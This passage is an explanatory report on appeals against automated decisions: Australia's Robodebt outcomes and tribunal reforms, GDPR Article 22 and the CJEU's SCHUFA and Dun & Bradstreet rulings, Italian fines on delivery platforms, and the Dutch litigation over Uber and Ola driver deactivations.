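Two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. The department reduced Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero after she sued, which left the court with little to decide. In Deanna Amato's case, the Commonwealth conceded in November 2019 that her debt, which relied on averaged income, was not valid. The court declared the debt invalid with both sides' consent.

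That month the government also announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. It had faced heavy public criticism since the end of 2016, according to a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report, so it is hard to say how much Amato's case achieved alone. But a public court declaration was much harder to dismiss than an unpublished tribunal decision. A class action was also starting then.

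The class action, filed in November 2019, extended relief to people who had never appealed. In 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. The November 2020 settlement provided for A$751 million in repayments and A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. In September 2024, after the royal commission reported, the lawyers appealed against that settlement and introduced new claims. A year later, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

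Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* confirms that the Federal Court approved the second agreement on June 23, 2026. The agreement also includes A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. People who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

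### Did the appeal system work?

Appeals largely worked for people whose cases went to tribunal members who found the error, as members repeatedly did. A recipient without a lawyer could get a free hearing and defeat a government department on a point of law. But about 114 decisions accepted the same method, so the result depended partly on which member heard the case.

For everyone else the tribunal made little difference. The 431 rulings amount to roughly one for every thousand people harmed. An unknown number of others will have succeeded through internal review or on different grounds. The *Social Security Issues Paper* by the Administrative Review Council, a government advisory body, notes that Services Australia publishes no figures on how many people request internal reviews or how those reviews end. Without those figures, outsiders can't work out the take-up rate or the correction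 share.

The rulings also failed to change the system, although they identified exactly what was wrong with it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes a Federal Court judge who wrote in 2021 that the Commonwealth could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court. Carney told ABC News (2023) that if the department had acted on his decisions, perhaps only a few hundred people would have suffered. That seems too low, since the online system had been running for six months when he made the March 2017 ruling. But the department could have spared most of the people who received debts over the next two and a half years.

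Better communication alone might not have been enough, because the department had known about the legal problem since 2014, and the lawyers who advised against appealing in 2018 understood what the rulings meant. The tribunal had no way to make the department either follow a ruling or challenge it in public.

### What the reforms since 2023 have changed

In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal. Kyrou, who became its president, identified five changes in the legislation that address the failures under Robodebt.

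| Weakness under Robodebt | Change |
|---|---|
| The public could not read first-tier rulings | The tribunal must publish decisions that its president considers legally significant or important for government policy |
| One member's ruling did not guide the next | A panel that includes a senior member can issue guidance decisions, which other non-judicial members must consider in similar cases |
| The department could stay away from hearings | The tribunal can order it to take part |
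| Nobody had to report a pattern across cases | Tribunal leaders must look for "systemic issues", and the president must notify ministers and agencies |
| The government had defunded the Administrative Review Council in 2015–16 | The council is back and can investigate such issues and report to Parliament through the Attorney-General |

Kyrou argued that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. He acknowledged that the department could still have avoided a guidance decision by settling, much as it avoided a judgment in Masterton's case. He thought the president could address this by alerting ministers and the council at the same time.

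The department still does not attend first-tier hearings unless the tribunal orders it to or it asks to take part. Legal aid groups prefer this because people without lawyers find the hearings less intimidating, but it also means officials don't hear challenges to their method.

The first real test of the new system concerned "income apportionment", an older practice of spreading the pay on a payslip across the fortnights it covered. Services Australia stopped using it in December 2020, and the old tribunal later found it unlawful. The tribunal changed the decision in 26% of first-tier welfare cases in 2022–23 and in 49% in 2023–24, when it made several rulings on the practice. In August 2024, in the case *FTXB*, the tribunal also cast doubt on how the department was recalculating the affected debts. The department announced in October that it would keep using its own interpretation during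 the appeal.

This time the disagreement was public. Kyrou raised it in his first systemic notice, *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024* (2024), which asked whether an agency should follow the tribunal's reading of the law in later cases unless someone overturns it. The Administrative Review Council decided not to hold an inquiry and answered 18 months after the notice, in its *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions* (2026). An agency that disagrees with a ruling may appeal, ask for a stay or pause the affected cases. Otherwise the council expects it to apply the ruling to everyone. This rule was missing under Robodebt, but the council only monitors and advises, and it can't force an agency to comply.

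The High Court unanimously accepted the department's interpretation six days before the council published its statement, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment following High Court decision*. Tribunals can be wrong too, and a department that had to apply every ruling immediately would sometimes spread a mistake to thousands of people. That is a good reason to let agencies appeal and pause cases in the meantime, but it doesn't excuse the department's conduct under Robodebt, when it neither appealed nor paused cases.

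By July 2026 Kyrou had issued only one other notice, according to the Administrative Review Tribunal's *Identifying and notifying systemic issues*. It concerned hardship caused by the tax office automatically seizing refunds to cover alleged family-benefit debts. The Administrative Review Council opened an inquiry, and its *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026) records that a bill before Parliament would deal with parts of the problem. This is the clearest example so far of individual appeals leading towards a change in the rules for everyone.

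Agencies have been slower to adapt. The Ombudsman examined four of them, including Services Australia, and found in 2024 that none had a public, agency-wide policy for learning from tribunal decisions. It recommended quarterly reports to senior executives on how often the tribunal overturned their agency's decisions, which would make a jump from 26% to 49% easy to notice.

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions by government. The royal commission recommended that the government consider one, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, and published business rules and algorithms. It also recommended considering a body to audit the systems. The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle, and in July 2026 it assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney,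 an independent MP, introduced her own bill in September, but the government was unlikely to support it and was still consulting on its plans, according to a news report on her website, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

Automation has continued to cause errors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes how a system for job seekers cancelled 964 people's income support without considering their circumstances, which a 2022 change in the law had made mandatory. Santow and Sacher (2026) warned in June that a bill on disability support would allow automated decisions with few safeguards.

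Robodebt recipients already had a path to review, so guaranteeing one in a new law would add little. Published rules and independent audits could do more. An auditor could have checked the scheme's income averages against a random sample of payslips during the 2015 pilot, before most people received a debt notice and without waiting for anyone to appeal.

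## Article 22 of the GDPR and how it has been enforced

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, has restricted when organisations may leave important decisions to software. It applies to private employers as well as public agencies. The restriction applies before a decision is made, whereas Michigan and Australia let people appeal after software had produced a decision against them.

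### What the article covers

Article 22(1), reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. The right applies only when there is a decision about a particular person, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on that person.

"Solely" means that no human was meaningfully involved. Ending a contract has legal effects, and rejecting a job applicant usually counts as similarly significant. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Dr. Datenschutz's *Art. 22 DSGVO & AI Act*, a German legal explainer, lists preselecting applicants among the decisions that algorithms increasingly make. Smaller decisions are harder to classify. Losing one delivery order to another courier hardly matters,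 but a ranking that gives someone the worst shifts every week can cost them a large part of their income.

An employer may still use a solely automated decision in three situations: it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Consent is rarely valid in employment, because an applicant who needs the job can't freely refuse. That leaves employers mostly with the contract exception. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to produce a shortlist, but wrote that automation is not "necessary" if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal.

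An employer that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

The right to contest therefore depends on how the employer made the decision:

| How the employer made the decision | Position under Article 22 |
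|---|---|
| A person took a meaningful part | The article does not apply and gives no right to contest |
| Software alone, under the contract or consent exception | The worker can demand human intervention and contest the decision |
| Software alone, under a law that authorises it | The worker has whatever safeguards that law provides |
| Software alone, with no exception | The decision is unlawful, and the worker can complain to a regulator or sue |

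Article 22 sets few procedural rules. It does not require the reviewer to be independent or the employer to suspend the decision during the review. Under the GDPR's general rules, the employer has a month to respond to a request and can take two more if the request is complex, by which time it may have filled the job.

### A ban or a right to object

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22(1) applied only when a person invoked it. Those who thought so could point to the phrase "shall have the right" and to the article's place in the chapter on individual rights. On their reading, an employer could reject applicants automatically until one of them objected. The data protection authorities read it as a ban, so an employer would need one of the exceptions before it automatically rejected anyone.

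Whether Article 22 is a ban or only a right to object matters most to people who never appeal. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her can't object, but a ban applies to her anyway. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) read Article 22 as a ban in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the ban applies in principle whether or not anyone invokes it. But Article 22's safeguards work only on request, and somebody has to enforce the ban.

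Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask an organisation whether it made an automated decision about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decision's significance and likely consequences. Organisations should also disclose automated decision-making when they collect the data, but a line in a privacy notice is easy to miss. An access request is often the first practical step for someone who has received only a standard rejection email and wants to find out whether they have a case.

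### SCHUFA and the score that settles the outcome

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and she asked the agency how it had scored her. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its clients made the decisions. When Hesse's data protection authority declined to act, she sued the authority, and the Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

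In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision under Article 22 when it calculates a person's score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court's press release calls this a "determining role". The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The CJEU was also concerned that if only the lender made a decision, applicants would be left without an explanation, because the agency would not owe one under Article 15(1)(h) and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

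The same reasoning should apply to a job applicant. Suppose a hiring tool scores 1,000 applications and a recruiter opens only the top 50. The score has determined the outcome for the other 950 people, even though a human is running the process. If the recruiter reads all 1,000 and often departs from the ranking, the score probably isn't the decision. Many employers will fall between these two cases, and the Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. National courts have to decide whether reliance is strong from evidence the employer holds.

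Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the ruling puts the duty to comply on the scoring agency as well as the lender. This may not fully apply to hiring, because SCHUFA scores people for its own business, while many hiring vendors process applications on an employer's instructions. In that case, the GDPR generally makes the employer responsible, so the applicant should usually send the request to the employer first.

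### Dun & Bradstreet and the explanation a person can demand

The second ruling concerned an Austrian mobile phone contract worth €10 a month (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*). The operator turned a customer down because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she asked for the logic behind it. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by giving her neither meaningful information nor an adequate reason for withholding it. She still didn't get a proper explanation and had to go back to court to enforce the decision. The enforcement court referred the case to the CJEU in 2022, and the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

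The CJEU held that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a generic account of how scoring works is enough. The Court suggested that a company might explain how far the result would have changed if the person's data had been different.

A rejected applicant could use this to learn, for example, that a tool recorded two years of experience when she had seven. Freiesleben and colleagues would accept an error like that as grounds for reversal if it changed the result. The Court's suggestion about different data is less useful to an applicant who thinks the tool itself is flawed, because it mainly shows her how to improve her chances next time.

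Companies often respond to such requests by claiming trade secrets. Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that does so must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she can see. The court did not order companies to publish their algorithms. An Austrian provision had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret, and datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains why that was contrary to EU law. Companies can therefore no longer rely on a blanket refusal. But to challenge a secrecy claim, an applicant still has to go to a regulator or a judge, and few people will do that over one job application.

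### Enforcement against employers

The best-known survey of the early cases is *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022), which Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna wrote for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. They collected 19 court rulings and more than 50 decisions, opinions and pieces of guidance from regulators. These documents cover every sector, including credit, education and policing, so only some concern employment.

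These are cases that reached an authority. There appear to be no published figures on how many workers ask an employer for human intervention under Article 22, how many contest a decision, or how many win. The GDPR does not require companies to report these numbers.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, inspected food delivery companies in 2019 and fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, €2.6 million in June 2021. Foodinho used customer ratings, acceptance of orders and other data to score about 19,000 riders, and those with higher scores could book shifts first. The Garante found that the company had not properly explained the system or ensured that its results were accurate. Foodinho also had no procedure for riders to reach a human, state their view or contest decisions, including decisions that shut some of them out of work.

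The Garante ordered Foodinho to create those safeguards, check its data and algorithms for errors and bias, and prevent discriminatory use of ratings. The company had 60 days to begin correcting the violations and another 90 to finish changing the algorithms.

In July 2021 the Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million over its treatment of about 8,000 riders. The faults and the required changes were similar. Deliveroo said it had stopped using its shift-booking system in November 2020, so that change can't be credited to the order. A trade union had separately sued over the system, and in December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that its ranking discriminated against riders by treating every late cancellation alike, even when the reason was illness or a strike.

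In October 2022, a Foodinho rider named Sebastian Galassi died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence, and the company's system sent him a message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking the terms. The Garante opened an inquiry and in November 2024 fined Foodinho another €5 million over the data of more than 35,000 riders. It again found that riders lacked a proper way to obtain human intervention and contest decisions about their scores and orders. It ordered the company to rewrite its deactivation messages, which hadn't told riders they could challenge the decision, and banned it from using facial recognition to check riders' identities.

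| Order | Fine | Riders affected | What happened to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodinho, June 2021 | €2.6 million | about 19,000 | The Garante found the contestation safeguards still inadequate in 2024 |
| Deliveroo, July 2021 | €2.5 million | about 8,000 | Deliveroo had dropped shift booking before the order |
| Foodinho, November 2024 | €5 million | more than 35,000 | The Garante required new messages and an end to facial recognition |

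The Garante does not appear to have issued a comparable second order against Deliveroo. This is weak evidence that Deliveroo complied, since the Garante acted against Foodinho again only after a death had drawn attention to the company. Each Foodinho fine came to about €140 per rider, which may have been cheaper than employing enough people to review decisions properly.

These orders addressed the system itself, which individual appeals in Michigan and Australia rarely did, and they did not depend on any rider appealing. But the Garante only learned that an important part of its first order had not worked when it went back three years later.

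Larger penalties may give companies more reason to comply. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber, 165 times Foodinho's second fine, to decisions under Article 22.

### The problem of the token human

The main criticism of Article 22 is that an employer can escape it by adding a person to the process. For example, a recruiter might spend an afternoon clicking "reject" for 400 applicants with low scores. If those clicks count as human involvement, the applicants lose both the protection of the ban and the right to contest under Article 22, even though the software has in effect rejected them.

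Under regulators' 2018 guidelines, an employer that routinely applies the software's result can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm it. The oversight must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found that authorities also examine matters such as how a company organises its reviews and trains its staff. In 2023, Dutch appeal judges took a similar approach to Uber's account deactivations. SCHUFA also makes the article harder to avoid, because the score can be the decision even if a person at another company formally acts on it.

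So the criticism is more accurate about what will happen to most applicants than about the law itself. To show that a review was a sham, someone needs to know how long the reviewer spent on each case, what information they had and how often they disagreed with the software. Only the employer has those records. A regulator can demand them, as the Garante did, but it will inspect few employers.

Article 22 also doesn't apply when a recruiter studies an application carefully but trusts a mistaken score too much, because the human involvement is still meaningful. The applicant may have a discrimination claim or a right to correct her data, but she can't contest the decision under Article 22. Two newer EU laws, the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act, cover some decisions of this kind.

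### The UK's replacement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*). The new rules took effect in February 2026.

They define a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which puts the regulators' test into the statute. An organisation must consider how far it relied on profiling when judging whether involvement was meaningful. Ministers could tighten or loosen the definition by making regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

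The larger change is that most employers no longer need an exception to make solely automated decisions about applicants and workers, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data, for which the old restrictions largely remain. In return, employers must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The British version may be at least as good as the European one for someone who knows about a decision and wants to contest it. Its safeguards apply to significant automated decisions generally, and the employer can't respond to a request by disputing which exception it used. Someone who never appeals is worse off, because she has lost a ban that applied without her having to do anything. Given how few people appealed in Michigan, the change probably leaves most applicants worse off.

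### The EU's proposed rewording

The European Commission proposed its own changes in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would replace the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which an organisation may make them. It would keep the three exceptions, but the contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision.

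Today, an employer with 30 applicants can't easily claim that it needs software to reject 20 of them. Under the new wording, it could argue that choosing among applicants is necessary for entering into an employment contract, and that it doesn't matter whether a recruiter could do it instead. Almost any hiring decision might then qualify for the exception. Applicants would keep the right to contest, but the ban would protect far fewer of them.

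The Commission says the changes clarify the rules and give companies more legal certainty. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the changes move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also criticises the shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. These objections seem right, at least about the contract exception.

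EU member states have shifted their position on changing Article 22. An early compromise appeared to remove the changes, a step that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. By June, the draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) had restored the wording that framed Article 22 as a right but kept the broader contract exception. The restored wording would not help an applicant whose employer could use that exception.

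The Commission also wants to let organisations refuse access requests from people who "abuse" their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. A worker who asks for her records to challenge a dismissal might have to argue about her motives before she sees any evidence. The June draft is narrower, since the employer would have to demonstrate an abusive intention. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports that, according to a European Trade Union Institute study, the Commission's proposal weakens workers' data rights. It also notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

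The member states settled their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its own. A joint draft from two of its committees in June largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to reach a position in February 2027, after which negotiations on the final text can start. The 2018 version of Article 22 remains in force in the EU.

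## Uber and Ola drivers in the Dutch courts

Sham reviews are hard to expose, but a small group of drivers persuaded an appeal court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, that Uber's review of their cases had little substance. It took them until 2023, and they won mostly information.

### The drivers and the accusations

The drivers worked for Uber or for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company with drivers in Britain. All but one, who was based in Portugal, belonged to a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps gig workers obtain the data companies hold on them, organised the litigation. Its director, James Farrar, and the union's president, Yaseen Aslam, were already well known for winning a case against Uber in the UK Supreme Court (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021).

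In July 2020, British drivers filed a complaint demanding to know what data Uber's algorithms recorded about them (Meyer, 2020, *Taxi drivers want to know what Uber's algorithms know*). Later that year, three British drivers and one Portuguese driver filed a second case, about deactivation (*Uber drivers take legal action against unfair dismissal claims on GDPR grounds*).

Uber had accused all four drivers of fraud. It sent each a message saying that the decision was final and that they could not get their accounts back. According to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done. Another driver learned years later that the problem was cancellation fees. The union suspected that Uber was dismissing people for poor performance and calling it fraud to avoid the procedures an employer would have to follow.

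### The first judgments

The Amsterdam District Court ruled on three cases in March 2021. One concerned the four deactivations, and the other two concerned access to data held by Uber and by Ola.

Uber won the main point about deactivation. Its software looked for signs of fraud, but two employees on its risk team had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver, as WageIndicator's *March 2021* explains. According to van Helden's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (2021), the court accepted this as meaningful human involvement, so the decisions fell outside Article 22. Uber still had to give two of the drivers the data it had used against them.

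Ola did worse. The court held that Ola had made a solely automated decision when it deducted money from one driver's earnings without any human involvement. It ordered Ola to explain the logic behind the decision, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) write that no Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation before. The court also ordered Ola to disclose the "fraud probability score" and earnings profile that it kept on each driver, according to ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*.

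Uber argued that drivers who demanded their data as a group were abusing their rights. The court disagreed and accepted that unions and groups like Worker Info Exchange could set up a trust in which workers pool their data. Companies could revive Uber's argument if the EU adopts the European Commission's proposal on "abusive" access requests.

The union and Worker Info Exchange were unhappy with one part of the rulings. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that the court expected drivers to show that a decision was automated before they could demand an explanation of it. Drivers would usually need the explanation to show that the decision was automated.

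### The reinstatement order

In a separate case, the same court ordered Uber to restore drivers' accounts within a week. One driver had lost an account over irregular trips and another over software that manipulates the driver app, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The court declared that the decisions to remove the accounts were solely automated and awarded €3,536.89 in costs.

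This was a default judgment because Uber did not appear to defend itself. In such cases a Dutch court normally grants the claim without testing the facts, so the ruling is poor evidence of how Uber's reviewers worked. The ruling became news in April 2021. UK Human Rights Blog dates it April 14, but lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022) give February 24, which would put it before the March judgments.

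According to UNLEASH (2021), Uber said a human examined every deactivation and that it would challenge the judgment, citing its win in March. It is unclear how that challenge ended or whether any of these drivers worked for Uber again.

### How the appeal court examined Uber's reviewers

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three appeals, brought by the four deactivated drivers, six drivers seeking data from Uber and three seeking data from Ola. It reversed the finding that Uber's human review had been meaningful.

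Uber told the court that members of its risk team in Krakow had investigated each case manually after receiving a signal of possible fraud. The judges wanted to know what those people had actually contributed. WageIndicator's *April 2023* and TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, which draws heavily on the drivers' press release, report several gaps in Uber's evidence:

- Uber had not made clear what qualifications the employees had or how much they knew.
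- Nobody had spoken to the drivers or given them a chance to respond before the decision.
- The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had temporarily blocked a driver, talked to them and only then decided whether to make the block permanent.

The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", and it treated three of the four deactivations as solely automated. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court refused the remaining driver's request for information. This was apparently the driver whom Uber had told what the accusation was about.

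The judges found that Uber, which had the records, had failed to prove that the Krakow staff did more than approve every flag without looking. They did not find that the staff had actually done this. Putting the burden of proof on Uber is a large practical improvement for drivers, who have no such records.

The district court was reassured that two people had to agree, whereas the appeal court was interested in whether anyone had talked to the driver. The appeal court's concern seems better founded. Two reviewers who see the same flag and haven't heard from the driver can easily make the same mistake, and the driver may know something that isn't in the data, such as why so many passengers cancelled.

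Even so, a company could train its reviewers, have them phone every driver and still follow the software almost every time. The most useful measure would be the share of flags that reviewers reject. If they clear only 3 of every 1,000 flagged drivers, either the software is very accurate or the review adds little. Checking a sample of cases would show which explanation is right.

Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including meaningful human review. It pointed out that the lower court had accepted them, and that the rulings concerned a few UK drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances.

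### Which other processes the court covered

The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, listed five kinds of process that the appeal court had placed under Article 22:

- assigning rides to drivers
- calculating prices
- rating drivers
- calculating fraud probability scores
- deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud

The first two affect every driver, including those who never face an accusation. In March 2021 the district court found that Uber's automated dispatching did not affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. A single fare matters little, but the appeal court looked at pricing as a whole and described it as a series of "successive decisions, each with financial consequences" that together determine a driver's income.

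According to Metikoš, the court applied the GDPR's right to an explanation only to solely automated decisions, which excludes those in which a human takes a meaningful part. Austria's data protection authority had read the right more broadly in 2020. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Under the Dutch reading, if Uber improved its human review enough to satisfy the court, it would no longer have to explain to drivers how the fraud software works, even though the software would still determine who is investigated.

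### Trade secrets

Uber and Ola argued that explaining their systems would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters avoid detection. Dutch law lets a company refuse an access request to protect the rights of others, but only as far as necessary and proportionate. The court held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, since the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information.

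A driver was entitled to know which factors the company had considered and roughly how much weight each carried, in enough detail to understand the reasons for the decision. The companies did not have to hand over the algorithm. The CJEU took a similar position two years later in Dun & Bradstreet.

### The penalties

Six months after the appeal ruling, three drivers were back in the district court, saying Uber still hadn't explained its decisions. On October 5, 2023, the court agreed in two of the three cases.

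Uber had given those two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, more information about the human review but none about the automated flags that started the process, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. It also argued again that the decisions had not been automated, a claim the appeal court had already rejected. The judge wrote that Uber might be withholding information deliberately to avoid giving "an insight into its business and revenue model". The judge refused to cap the penalty for not complying, which was €4,000 a day and had by then reached €584,000, the equivalent of 146 days.

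Uber could have given the other drivers the kind of explanation it gave the third. According to *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023), a TechCrunch report, an automated rule compared the number of rides he completed with the number of cancelled rides for which he received a fee. The rule flagged possible fraud because he had collected a disproportionate number of those fees in a short time.

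The driver wanted to know the cancellation ratio Uber used as its threshold. The judge sided with Uber, which had argued that anyone who knew the ratio could safely cheat just below it. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the ratio limits what the driver can do with the information he gets. He can check whether Uber counted his rides correctly and explain why the cancellations happened. But if he finds Uber counted five cancellations too many, he can't tell whether the correct number would have kept him below the threshold.

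Commenting on this ruling, Uber said the court had confirmed that human teams carried out the reviews, and that those teams are specially trained to spot behaviour that could affect rider safety. People did carry out the reviews, but the appeal court objected that Uber could not show what difference they made.

It is unclear whether Uber paid the €584,000 penalty or appealed against it, and whether either side took the main case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

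### What the case cost

The deactivation case had lasted about three years by the time of the penalty ruling, and any driver Uber had deactivated in 2018 had been waiting for five. The drivers needed help from a union, from Worker Info Exchange and from a Dutch law firm. Jacob Turner, a British lawyer, advised the firm on international and comparative law (Fountain Court).

The three appeals covered at most 13 drivers. Of the four drivers in the deactivation case, the appeal court refused one an explanation and considered the explanation another had received sufficient. The other two were still waiting for theirs in October 2023. No court had yet examined whether any of the four had committed fraud. In the default case, the court ordered Uber to restore drivers' accounts, but without hearing Uber's side.

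So even the successful claimants had mostly obtained the reasons and data behind the decision, which is an early step in challenging it. An Australian welfare recipient could challenge a Robodebt debt at a tribunal without a lawyer and have it set aside, but these drivers had no equivalent. Few people could afford to go to court just to find out why they lost their job. The €584,000 would be worth a great deal to two drivers, but they could not have counted on it when they sued.

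Uber has not published how many people it deactivates for fraud or how many dispute the decision, so the number of drivers in the same position and the take-up and reversal rates are also unknown.

### Whether Uber changed its procedures

The best evidence that Uber changed anything for other drivers comes from a regulator. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The case went to the Dutch authority because of where Uber has its headquarters. The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending personal data outside the EU, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

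The Dutch authority imposed the €825 million fine in August 2026, for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber's systems, with no human involvement, had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and had temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings. The fine was the second-largest under the GDPR. The court's penalty of €4,000 a day would take more than 560 years to reach the same amount.

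Uber disputes much of this. According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, it said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But that figure leaves out the drivers its systems suspended for suspected fraud. Even a brief suspension can be serious for someone with no other income, and the regulator's deputy chair stressed that drivers lost their income "from one moment to the next".

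Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, does not say when Uber stopped or what it changed. Uber has appealed the fine, and there is no final ruling.

If Uber did change its system, the lawsuits in Amsterdam may have contributed, but the regulator was investigating during the same years and could impose far larger penalties. The period the regulator examined ended before the appeal court ruled, so Uber may have made any changes before that ruling. There is less evidence about Ola, and it is unclear whether the company changed anything for drivers who had not sued.

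Individual rights still contributed to the regulator's case. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, had helped the French drivers request data about the decisions affecting them, which eventually led to the Dutch investigation. One driver's data rarely proves much about a system, but 171 drivers supported by an organisation gave regulators a reason to investigate. The fine does not compensate the drivers, so PersonalData.io is preparing a class action.

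### The new claims over pay

The drivers' organisations have since shifted their focus from deactivation to pay. In August 2026, TaxiPoint reported that an organisation called DRA was preparing a collective claim in Britain that would cover algorithmic management, access to data and pay.

The nonprofit foundation Stichting WIE International has brought a collective claim against Uber in the Netherlands, summarised in its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve action*. The claim covers everyone who has driven for Uber in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK since December 2020. The foundation argues that Uber breaks Article 22 of the GDPR whenever its software sets a driver's pay or decides which driver gets a ride. It wants Uber to stop doing this, delete the data it used to train its models and compensate the drivers.

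The foundation hired the economics consultancy Oxera to estimate the losses. In preliminary findings, Oxera estimated that 48% of the drivers in its Dutch data were earning less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% had lost an average of £5,337. These figures were produced for a claimant, and no court has tested them. The data came from access requests, which drivers who suspect they are losing money may be more likely to make.

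A collective claim avoids some of the weaknesses of the earlier cases, since a driver doesn't have to notice or contest a bad decision to benefit. The foundation is also asking for much more than the explanation of pricing and ride assignment that the appeal court ordered Uber to give in 2023. It wants a court to rule that Uber may not automate those decisions in this way at all. Uber could respond that automation is necessary to perform its contracts with drivers, because no human dispatcher could price and assign every ride in time. The foundation says that none of Article 22's exceptions applies. If the EU adopts the broader contract exception in the Digital Omnibus, Uber will find it easier to argue for future rides that the contract exception applies.

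## Ride-hailing and delivery workers' appeals in Washington State and New York

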